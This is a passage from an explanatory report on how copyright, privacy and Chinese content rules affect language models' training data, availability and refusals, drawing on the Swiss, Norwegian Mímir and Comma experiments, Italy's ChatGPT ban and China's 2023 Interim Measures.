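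Two kinds of copyright rule can shift a model's knowledge in opposite directions. The Swiss opt-out filter slightly raised the share of personal blogs because bloggers rarely block crawlers, whereas a requirement for open licences removes most blogs because few bloggers attach one.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger Comma models, each with 7 billion parameters. The first trained on 1 trillion tokens. On more than half of the tests, it beat models of the same size and training length that had trained on unlicensed text, such as the first version of Meta's Llama, and it led by a wide margin on programming. The second trained on 2 trillion tokens and was competitive with Llama 2. However, they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach that length, and they expect the repetition held the model back. A licence rule may therefore weaken a model only slightly in a short training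 run but more in a long one, when the permitted text runs out.

### Licence status and quality

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, training the same model on nine datasets with fixed settings and, where possible, English text. These are the average scores on 11 tests for models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens.

| Dataset | Licence status | Average score |
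|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | Mixed or unspecified | 64 |
| DCLM | Mixed or unspecified | 59 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mixed or unspecified | 57 |
| MixtureVitae | Permissive | 56 |
| HPLT-2.0 | Mixed or unspecified | 56 |
| SlimPajama | Mixed or unspecified | 55 |
| The Pile | Mixed or unspecified | 54 |
| Comma | Permissive | 50 |
| CommonCorpus (English part) | Permissive | 47 |

Two of the three permissive datasets rank at the bottom, and Comma is 7 points behind FineWeb-Edu. But scores for the six datasets without a licence requirement span 10 points. How developers select and mix their text evidently matters at least as much as its licence. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that licence status alone does not predict performance.

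Their main evidence for this is MixtureVitae, which nearly matches FineWeb-Edu. It is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because its position depends almost entirely on two tests that reward the large amount of maths, code, reasoning and instruction material its developers added. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu leads by 64 to 59. Much of the added material is also synthetic, or written by language models. If those models were trained on copyrighted books, the synthetic text may contain some of what they learned from them. Kandpal and colleagues left out such text because the law has not settled whether a model trained on unlicensed works can produce openly licensed ones. Several of the researchers behind the comparison also helped to build MixtureVitae.

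MixtureVitae ranked eighth of the nine datasets with models of 0.13 billion parameters but fourth with models of 1.7 billion, which is a reason to be careful with results from small models. Conclusions about a data rule could also change at 70 billion parameters.

### Apertus, and the difference that budget makes

Apertus is a much larger model whose developers applied the same January 2025 opt-outs as Fan and colleagues. It comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained the first release on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. To limit memorisation, they used the Goldfish objective, a training method that skips some tokens when scoring the model's predictions, so that the model does not learn any passage as an unbroken sequence. According to *Apertus*, this prevented word-for-word recall even of passages repeated 128 times in training.

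No otherwise identical version of Apertus was trained on unfiltered text, so nobody can calculate its data compliance gap. Outsiders can only compare it with models that also differ in budget, languages and post-training. Its developers describe the first release as the strongest fully open model on multilingual tests, where "fully open" means that the training data is public too. Heise's *Apertus tested*, a review of the 70-billion-parameter version, noted that the developers themselves had ranked it below the state of the art in their report.

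The successor, Apertus 1.5, came out in July 2026. In *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the developers describe the smaller version's performance as comparable to that of other models of similar size. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports over four million downloads and some real-world uses, but also weaknesses on key tasks that still make the model less competitive.

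The most direct comparison with a 2026 commercial model is in *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*, by the web agency Liip. In August 2026, Liip tested Apertus 1.5 in a chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich. It compared the results with those of GPT-5.6 Luna, which already ran the live chatbot and is the smallest model in an OpenAI family released that July. Liip warns that the two systems are not directly comparable, and the test cannot isolate the effect of training data.

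The obvious alternative explanation is the amount of computation used to train each model. A common estimate of this is 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives the following figures for the models in this comparison.

| Model | Rule for training text | Parameters | Tokens | Operations (× 10²¹) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues' main models | With and without opt-outs | 1.5 billion | 0.1 trillion | 0.9 |
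| Comma, longer run | Open licences only | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 84 |
| Apertus 1.5, small | Opt-outs respected | 8 billion | 19 trillion | 910 |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | Not published | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1,700 |
| Apertus 1.5, large | Opt-outs respected | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7,100 |

Qwen3 8B beats both Comma models on most tests, but it was trained with at least 20 times as much computation. Comma performs about as well as models with similar computing budgets, so its gap with Qwen3 is probably due mostly to the length of training rather than to the licences. The small Apertus model had about half of Qwen3's computation, and around 40% of the first release's training text was in languages other than English, which does little for its scores on English tests.

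Liip calls instruction following a clear weak spot of Apertus 1.0. The developers improved it in version 1.5 through better post-training, still using only fully open data, so the weakness did not come mainly from missing websites. This improvement and the near-zero gap in the Swiss experiment suggest that opt-outs account for little of Apertus's lag behind the leading models, although nobody has tested this at 70 billion parameters.

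Licence rules for post-training data could matter more. The Apertus team also excluded post-training datasets with restrictive licences, and the effect on its models is unknown. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) reports a small experiment that hints at the effect. Li trained an existing model to read reports of medical trials and say whether a treatment had raised or lowered an outcome, once with all 2,657 available articles and once with only the 1,431 whose licences allow free reuse. The restricted version was 1.2 percentage points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 2.1. It had little more than half as many training articles, so the loss may come entirely from the smaller number rather than from which articles the licences excluded. Training a third version on 1,431 articles picked at random would separate the two explanations.

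## Norway's test of books and newspapers in training data

Researchers on Norway's Mímir project ran a similar experiment, comparing models trained with and without protected Norwegian books and newspapers. Unlike the Swiss team, they found a clear gap. Adding the protected text raised the overall score by 6.73%, but it made very little difference when training began from an existing foreign model. Norway now pays newspapers for their text, and its National Library adds that text to existing foreign models.

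### Why the government wanted an experiment

The National Library of Norway asked the government how copyright applied to training Norwegian models. On 8 December 2023 the Ministry of Culture and Equality responded with an assignment, reproduced in NTNU's *The project “MIMIR” on copyrighted content*. The library was to find out whether protected text made Norwegian models better and to propose ways of paying the people who had created it, according to *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026) by Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers. The Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material* describes the aim as gathering evidence for possible agreements between the state and rights holders.

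Few countries could have run this test. Norwegian law makes the National Library responsible for collecting and preserving what the country's publishers produce, a system known as legal deposit. The library also has agreements with rights holders that let it use text for language technology. Legal deposit and these agreements gave the researchers nearly all Norwegian books and most newspapers. A private developer would have had to buy and scan the books, or take them from a pirate library.

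Nasjonalbiblioteket's *Mímir-prosjektet* (2024) explains that the library worked with the University of Oslo and the technical university NTNU. The library itself hoped to use the text whose value it was testing.

### How the researchers compared the models

The experiment compared a base corpus of about 40 billion words, which excluded copyrighted books and newspapers from publishers, with an extended corpus of 82 billion words that included them. The base corpus still contained web text, and most web pages are also under copyright, so the experiment measured the effect of adding publishers' works, not the effect of all copyrighted text.

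The team trained one model from scratch on each corpus. It then repeated the comparison starting from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model that the French company Mistral had already trained on a large collection of text. The researchers also trained the base model further on particular kinds of protected text to see which were useful. According to the National Library of Norway's *The Mimir Project Technical Report* (2025), these collections included 5.3 billion words of fiction and 12.4 billion of non-fiction. Another collection combined the non-fiction with newspapers, and subtracting the non-fiction leaves about 8 billion words of newspaper text.

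The team trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each, counting versions it further trained to follow instructions. Training them took 270,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one specialised chip for about 31 years. The models were more than four times as large as those in the main Swiss comparison, but 25 times smaller than GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT.

The researchers then tested the models on 28 tasks in Norwegian, including reading comprehension, translation, summarising and judging whether a review is positive. They combined the results into one score.

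| Protected text added | Starting point | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|
| All | Trained from scratch | +6.73% |
| Newspapers only | Trained from scratch | +6.37% |
| Fiction only | Trained from scratch | −1.40% |
| All | Mistral 7B | Very small |

The newspapers account for almost all of the gain. The model with all the protected text was only 0.36 points ahead of the one with newspapers alone, although the books contain about twice as many words as the newspapers. In the Swiss experiment, removing news publishers from the training data did no visible harm.

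Fiction seems to have made the model slightly worse, but the result depends on the tasks used. Training on novels may help a model write dialogue or keep a long story consistent, and tests of translation and reading comprehension would barely measure those skills.

### How far to trust the 6.73%

The overall score adds up different kinds of measures. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the score is the percentage correct. For translation and summarising, a program measures how closely the model's text matches one written by a person. A five-point gain on one scale isn't equivalent to a five-point gain on another, and tasks whose scores change a lot have more influence on the total. A model that scores 6.73% higher overall therefore doesn't necessarily get 6.73% more answers right.

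The researchers also did not establish whether the differences were statistically significant. Retraining the same model several times with different random starting weights would show how much the score varies by chance, but 17 models spread over this many combinations of text allow few repeats. The drop of 1.40% for fiction could easily be due to chance. The gains of more than 6% are less likely to be, especially since they appear both in the models with newspapers and in those with all the protected text.

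A more serious problem is that the extended corpus differs from the base corpus in more than copyright. It is twice as large and contains more foreign-language text. It has 42 billion more words, but the protected books and newspapers come to only about 26 billion, so some 16 billion of the added words seem to be something else.

Size alone could matter a great deal. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, or 140 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters. At roughly two tokens per Norwegian word, the base corpus has 80 billion tokens and the extended one 164 billion. A model of that size trained from scratch on the base corpus has too little text by this rule, and another 42 billion words of decent free text might have helped it as much as the publishers' works did. Separating the effect of size from that of copyrighted text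 would have required a third corpus of 82 billion words without the publishers' works.

### Why the gap nearly vanished with Mistral

The researchers offer two explanations for the small difference between the models that started from Mistral. One is that the quantity of text matters more than its licence status, and because Mistral had already learned from a lot of text, the additional books and newspapers added less. The other is that Mistral had already seen similar text, possibly including protected works, in which case the "base" version wasn't really trained without them.

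The quantity explanation fits the calculation above, but the results for newspapers and fiction indicate that the kind of text matters too, at least for a model trained from scratch. If only the number of words mattered, fiction should have helped at least a little, and all the protected text should have helped much more than the newspapers alone.

Mistral has not published its model's training data, so it is hard to check what the data included. Norwegian books were probably not a large part of it. Researchers at the business school BI and the university OsloMet searched Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta and others used for training, and found works by only 27 Norwegian authors published in Norway, according to Digi.no's *Norske bøker brukt til å trene KI* (2026). Mímir's fiction corpus alone lists more than 117,000 documents. Mistral's data may well have included Norwegian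 news articles, since many are free to read online and web crawls collect them. It almost certainly included English books and news, which could have taught the model much of what the 28 tasks require, such as following an argument or summarising an article.

To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could take a Comma model, which was trained only on openly licensed text, and continue training it on each of the two Norwegian corpora. If the gap was again very small, quantity would be the better explanation, but if it came back, the better explanation would be Mistral's earlier exposure to protected text.

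### Why a small language may lose more

English has so much text online that a developer can lose many sources and still find the same facts elsewhere. Norwegian has about five million speakers and two written standards, Bokmål and the less common Nynorsk. *GKI opphavsretten og de redaktørstyrte mediene*, a report from the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (MBL), states that the open Norwegian corpus held 6.9 billion words in 2024. The protected books and newspapers in Mímir hold almost four times as many. A rule that limited developers to openly licensed text would therefore deprive a Norwegian model of most of its Norwegian text, but would still leave trillions of tokens of English for training.

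Copies also offer less protection in Norwegian. For example, a council decision reported in *Fjuken*, a small local paper, may not be described anywhere else. The problem is presumably worse for Nynorsk and worse still for the Sámi languages, which far fewer people write.

NTNU's *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts* argues that models trained mainly on text from English-speaking cultures will reflect those cultures. This is plausible, but an overall score from 28 tasks can't show whether newspapers change a model's outlook or only its command of Norwegian.

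The argument applies most clearly to rules that require permission. Under an opt-out rule, the opposite could be true, since the Apertus filter removed more from English than from other languages.

The Mistral result also limits the argument. A small country such as Norway can take a foreign model that has learned to reason and summarise from other languages and train it on Norwegian text. The model would still lack facts that appear only in Norwegian sources, but its general ability would suffer much less than Mímir's models trained from scratch suggest. The country would, however, depend on a foreign company and may know nothing about that company's training data.

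### The newspaper agreement

Kopinor's members took Mímir as proof that their works were valuable and negotiated on that basis. Kopinor's annual report, *Årsmelding 2025* (2026), describes separate talks with the National Library during 2025 on newspapers and on books. The two sides signed the newspaper agreement on 19 December 2025.

Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) cites Mímir as establishing the "substantial value" of protected text. The state pays 45 million kroner (roughly €4 million) a year, adjusted for inflation, and the agreement cannot end before January 2028. In return, the library may train on newspaper text that is at least a year old. Publishers can withdraw their works from future training, but this does not affect models already trained and released. If so many withdraw that the remaining text is no longer representative, the library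 can renegotiate or leave the agreement.

The library cannot share the newspaper corpus with other companies without the publishers' permission. A foreign developer can crawl whatever Norwegian papers have put online, but it doesn't get the library's collection. In this case, copyright and a public archive together give Norwegian models text that foreign competitors lack. The library publishes the resulting models for anyone to download, including outside Norway. According to the National Library of Norway, its licence forbids using them to deliberately reproduce the training material or to run a service that mainly replaces the newspapers.

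The first models trained under the agreement came out on 10 August 2026, in a series called Borealis. In *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles* (Nygård-Hansen, 2026), the library's IT director, Wilfred Østgulen, explains that the library takes Google's open Gemma models and trains them further on Norwegian text, because it would otherwise have no chance of keeping up. The agreement expressly does not cover the text such a model learned from earlier, even though its preamble accuses the global technology companies of relying largely on unlawful copying.

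Norway is therefore paying for newspapers in the situation where its own experiment found the least benefit from protected text. It still has reasons to pay, since the result for Mistral may not hold for Gemma, recent articles contain facts too new to be in older models' training data, and the government also wants authors and publishers to be compensated for the use of their work. But the 6.73% figure cannot be used to predict how much the newspapers improve Borealis. The library could measure that by training a second version without them.

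The experiment did not determine the price either. Pernille Børset, head of legal at the Media Businesses' Association, told the trade magazine *Journalisten* that it had been hard to find the right level because nobody had done this before. *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul* (Greger, 2026) reports that publishers keep half of the money and writers get the other half. Photographers get nothing, since the models train only on text. Journalists at each newspaper share equally, so those at small papers can receive more than those at large ones. A typical payment is between 2,000 and 4,000 kroner, and the maximum is about 10,000.

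### The dispute over books

Kopinor and the library have negotiated a similar agreement for books, but it can't take effect without public money. The government's proposed budget of 7 October 2026 covered the second year of newspaper payments but included nothing for books. A week later, the heads of Kopinor, the publishers' association and the association of non-fiction writers and translators protested that the government was stopping its own project halfway. They argued that books supply long, connected reasoning and specialist knowledge that newspapers lack, and that a model would undoubtedly be far better with books.

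Mímir gives them only weak support, because adding the books to the newspapers barely raised the score. The gain may look small because of the tests used. If books mainly help a model follow an argument over many pages, researchers need tasks with long texts to detect the benefit, and such tasks would make a stronger case for paying authors than the overall score does. The October proposal was not final. According to MBL's *Nå starter forhandlingene om statsbudsjettet* (2026), the governing Labour Party and four other parties began negotiating the 2027 budget on 6 November.

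## European privacy law: Italy's ChatGPT suspension and Meta's delayed models

Unlike copyright, which protects the writers of a text, privacy law protects the people the text describes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, even if it is already public. Web crawls contain a lot of such information, so the regulation could in principle change what information about Europeans a model contains. So far, its clearest effects have been on when and where people can use a model.

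### What the GDPR requires of developers

A company needs a legal basis to use personal data. Developers can't ask everyone mentioned on the web for consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interest". To do so, a company must have a lawful purpose, need the data for that purpose, and show that the interests of the people described do not outweigh its own. Those people can object to the use of their data or ask the company to correct or erase it. Stricter rules apply to sensitive information, such as health records.

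The rights to correction and erasure are easier to honour in a database, where someone can find a wrong birth date and change it, than in a language model, which doesn't store the date in any one place. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* notes that AI companies struggle to honour these rights because of how the models work. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI had replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block all answers about the person.

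In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion on AI models. The Board confirmed that legitimate interest can justify both developing and running a model, as Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues explain in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*. Under the opinion, a finished model falls outside the GDPR only if it is anonymous. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* calls this a high bar, because the chance of getting anyone's personal data out of the model must be insignificant. EDPB (2024) leaves national regulators to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

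Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead regulator for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025 (DPC, 2026). The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this supervision as a voluntary process that lets the regulator influence a product's design before launch. Outsiders can hardly study the results, because if a company alters a model before releasing it, they have no unaltered version to compare it with.

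The regulator's latest intervention concerns training data. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents would read while working in people's email and messaging accounts. On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that the companies had dropped these plans. The DPC considers such training a breach of the GDPR. It did not say whether the commitments also protect people outside Europe. If they don't, future models could learn from Americans' emails but not from Europeans'.

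The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88c would confirm that AI developers can rely on legitimate interest, and ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a related change to the rules on sensitive data. The package would also narrow the definition of personal data. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, information would no longer count as personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person.

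Agence Europe (2026) reports that member states rejected Article 88c in a compromise text dated 15 April 2026, although the EDPB had supported the article with safeguards. The text was a negotiating position and had no legal force. Dropping the article would not forbid training, because the EDPB already accepts legitimate interest as a legal basis under the existing rules. Developers would still have to justify each case, with less certainty about the outcome than under Article 88c.

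### Italy suspends ChatGPT

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that a fault on 20 March 2023 let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Besides the fault, the Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train the model.

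On 11 April the Garante agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions. OpenAI had to explain to users and non-users how it used their data, base its training on consent or legitimate interest, and let people object. It also had to let people correct false statements about themselves, or have them erased if correction was technically impossible. The remaining conditions were age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media.

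ChatGPT returned on 28 April. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) says the ban led within weeks to a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check. OpenAI told the regulator that it could erase inaccurate information but could not yet correct it. These were changes to the service, though the opt-out could also affect later models, but only by removing the data of people who opted out.

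The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It found that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 data breach and had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before it began. It also faulted the privacy notice, the lack of age checks and OpenAI's failure to run the campaign as ordered. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Italy Fines OpenAI over ChatGPT Privacy Rules Breach*, OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period, which implies revenue of just over €750,000.

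A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of that country. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so each national regulator could act. But in February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete by then. The judge ruled that it should have passed the whole case to Ireland because it had not yet reached a final decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

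The judge therefore never examined whether OpenAI had trained its models unlawfully. According to a March 2026 article from the Cross-Border Data Forum, this was the only final GDPR decision in Europe on the launch of generative AI, although regulators in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations. The article also describes a continuing Italian ban on DeepSeek's service. Italy has blocked chatbots on privacy grounds more than once, but its courts have not decided what the GDPR allows in training.

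### What happened to Italian programmers

In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used the suspension as a natural experiment, following more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days before the weekend the ban began with the four after it, then subtracted the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy.

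They found no clear effect overall. On an average day, 23.1% of users did some productive work on the site. The ban raised this share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 2.1. Italians did close fewer issues, which are reports of bugs or other tasks to resolve.

People who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later were about 10% more likely than expected to do some work in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving less experienced programmers code with errors they couldn't recognise, but acknowledge that it may simply have been a distraction. Account age is a rough measure of experience, since a veteran programmer can join GitHub late.

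Some Italians got around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) can make someone in Rome appear to be in another country. On the first working day after the ban, Google's 0-to-100 index of searches for VPNs was 52 points higher in Italy than the researchers' model predicted, and it averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%. The researchers had no daily figures for actual VPN use, so they could not calculate how many programmers could still use ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout.

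An earlier version of the paper had reached a far more dramatic result, and another team later found a moderate loss.

| Analysis | GitHub users | Compared with | Days under the ban | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | First two working days | Software releases down about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | First four working days | No clear change overall |
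| *Beyond Code* | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Four weeks | Output down 6.4% |

The 50% figure is the least reliable. It measures a drop in how many users published a finished version of a program, which is rare (about 2.4% did so on a given day). The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their output showed no significant change. Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that version of their paper with the larger study.

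The other two analyses disagree about beginners. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi and colleagues found that less experienced developers lost the most output without ChatGPT, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that such developers did more without it. Bonabi and colleagues also found that developers took up fewer new programming languages during the ban. They argue that a few days are too short to capture the effect, because programmers plan, write, test and revise over weeks. Their longer period is probably a better guide to the lasting effect, but it also leaves more time for something unrelated to happen in Italy and not in France or Portugal.

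All three analyses measure the effect of losing access to ChatGPT, not a change in the model.

### Meta's pause and its European licences

Meta's case bears more directly on training data. In June 2024 the company was about to train on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. It agreed to pause after talks with the Irish regulator, which then asked the EDPB for the opinion described above. When Meta resumed in May 2025, it had improved its notices and objection form, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. It had also added measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output.

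German courts declined to stop the training. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne rejected a consumer organisation's request for an emergency injunction, finding after a summary review that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. In August the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected a Dutch foundation's request because it did not consider the matter urgent. Both were emergency rulings, so neither is a final decision on whether the training is lawful.

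In August 2024, the Irish regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' public posts on X, formerly Twitter, to train xAI's chatbot Grok. X agreed to permanently stop using the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August of that year for this purpose.

During its own pause, Meta released several versions of its Llama models. The company had warned that without local data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product. That may be true for slang, regional humour and small languages, where social media supplies much of the available text, but Meta could still collect other European text from the web. Llama 3.1, released a month into the pause, officially supported German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. Meta also distributed the same weights everywhere, so any weakness caused by the missing data would have affected users outside Europe too.

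Meta withheld some models from the EU. Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, included two models that could process images as well as text. Their licence gave no rights to individuals living in the EU or companies based there, though Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with the models. The text-only models had no such restriction. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same exclusion, which covered both released models because both could process images.

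Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Its announcement came a month after the pause, so privacy law was probably part of the reason. But the EU's AI Act was also about to enter into force, and Meta was campaigning for looser rules, so it had an interest in drawing attention to the rules' drawbacks. The exclusion denied EU developers a licence but did not change the model.

Such cases seem to be a minority. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports a study that found 11% of advanced language model releases were delayed or blocked in Europe compared with the United States. The figure combines delayed and blocked releases, which affect users very differently.

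### The names ChatGPT would not write

At the end of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Typing it, even in the middle of a conversation, produced an error message and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* describes the same error when people asked the chatbot to read the name backwards. Willison's (2024) *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* lists five more affected names: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

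The block affected only the ChatGPT apps, not OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI had evidently filtered the names in the apps rather than removing them from the model. Researchers usually test models through the API, so they would have missed these refusals.

Privacy claims explain at most some of the blocked names. Scorza, who sat on the board of the Garante, is the clearest case. CaseGuard's *What ChatGPT Can't Do*, a blog post from a company that sells redaction software, reports that he had spoken openly about filing an erasure request. OpenAI attributed the block on Mayer's name to a malfunctioning privacy tool, according to a news report relayed by Mind Matters. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that OpenAI soon restored that name while several others stayed blocked.

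Defamation is a better explanation for two of the other blocked names. ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood, an Australian mayor, had been imprisoned for bribery, and he threatened to sue. It had also invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley, an American law professor, who said that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Sandra Wachter of Oxford University suggested in Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name* that legal risk from such falsehoods might explain some of the blocks. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* argues that removing people who complain loudly is easier than teaching users to distrust the output. Neither account explains why the name of Faber, a television journalist, was blocked. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had written critically about the right to be forgotten.

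Even if OpenAI blocked Scorza's name because of European law, it blocked the name for Americans too, so comparing the app's answers in Rome and New York would have shown no difference. The filter was also much cruder than the right to correction, because it blocked true information about these people and anyone who shared their names.

### The missing measurement

Privacy law has so far affected when and where models are available more than it has changed the models themselves. The evidence for this is uneven, because anyone can observe a ban or a late launch, but detecting an effect on a model's knowledge requires a test. There is still no measurement of whether leaving out Europeans' data makes a model worse at handling European languages and facts, and by how much.

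Researchers could use Meta's pause as one way to estimate this. They could ask Meta's models from before and after May 2025 about local life and slang in Spain and in Mexico, where European privacy law did not restrict Meta's use of posts. If the models improved more on Spain than on Mexico, the European posts might be the reason. Asking about both countries in the same language would keep language differences from skewing the comparison. The estimate would still be wrong if Meta had added other sources from Spain at the same time, and the researchers would need confirmation that the later models were trained on the posts.

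A retraining experiment would give a firmer answer, but only Meta has the full set of posts. Outside researchers could test a different privacy measure, the removal of personal information from training data, which the Apertus team applied to its data. They could train one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with personal information removed, and ask both about named people and about subjects that don't concern specific people. They should count false answers as well as missing ones, because a model trained without a person's real biography may produce a false one.

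## China's 2023 content rules and the refusals of nine models

China's rules for generative AI concern what a model may write, whereas European privacy law has mostly affected where people can use one. Any effect of China's rules should therefore be easier to find in a model's answers. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and early 2025. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, while none of the five American models refused more than 3%. The rules are probably an important reason for this gap, but the study can't show how much of it they explain.

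### What the Interim Measures require

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the rules for comment in April 2023. It issued the final version with six other government bodies on 10 July, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The final rules, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August.

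Article 4 requires AI services to uphold the "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. It forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, encourages separatism, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. It also forbids terrorist content, obscenity and false information. Some of these terms are vague. Almost any unwelcome fact about China might harm its image, for example, so a cautious company has reason to refuse more requests than the regulator would require.

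Other articles affect how developers build the model. Article 7 requires them to use lawful sources for training data and for any existing model they build on. Article 14 applies when a company discovers that its service has produced illegal content, which can happen through a single complaint. The company must stop the output, report it to the authorities and correct the model, for example by training it further, which changes its weights.

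Under Article 17, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service. Article 20 provides for technical measures against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them. China had already begun to block ChatGPT in February 2023.

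Pan and Xu describe the Measures as requiring government approval of every Chinese model before release, but the text exempts companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. Under the Measures, a Chinese company could therefore keep an unrestricted model for its own research. The text also does not mention publishing weights for download.

Filing has become routine, though the rules were still titled "interim" more than three years after they took effect. Companies filed 238 services in 2024, and by 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps had used a simpler registration with local authorities, open to services that run on a model someone else has already filed.

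### How the rules become tests

An engineer can't directly measure whether a chatbot upholds core socialist values. In February 2024 TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, published more concrete criteria in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a full national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, replaced them on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft it.

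The standard lists 31 risks, eight of which fall under core socialist values and closely follow Article 4. It also sets limits for training data and model answers.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample, before and after collection | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
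| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Companies must also keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight political risks, and update it every week.

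The limit for data sources could remove a lot of harmless text. If more than 5% of the sampled pages on a foreign news site contain forbidden content, the company cannot use any of the site, including its articles on football or medicine. Researchers could measure what a model loses by repeating the Swiss retraining experiment with this filter in place of the opt-outs.

The requirements in the last two rows of the table have opposite effects on how often a model refuses. A model that refuses every political question would fail, because the questions it must answer cover China's political system, history and national heroes. The easiest way to pass is to answer these questions in line with the official position. When a company improves its compliance, its model may therefore refuse less often, and a researcher who counts only refusals would mistake this for less censorship.

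The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any further processing, so an unrestricted model behind a strict filter would not meet it. This gives companies a reason to put restrictions into the weights.

The standard also has a copyright provision similar to the European one. Companies that follow the standard may not collect pages that a website has closed to crawlers through robots.txt, although China has no statutory opt-out.

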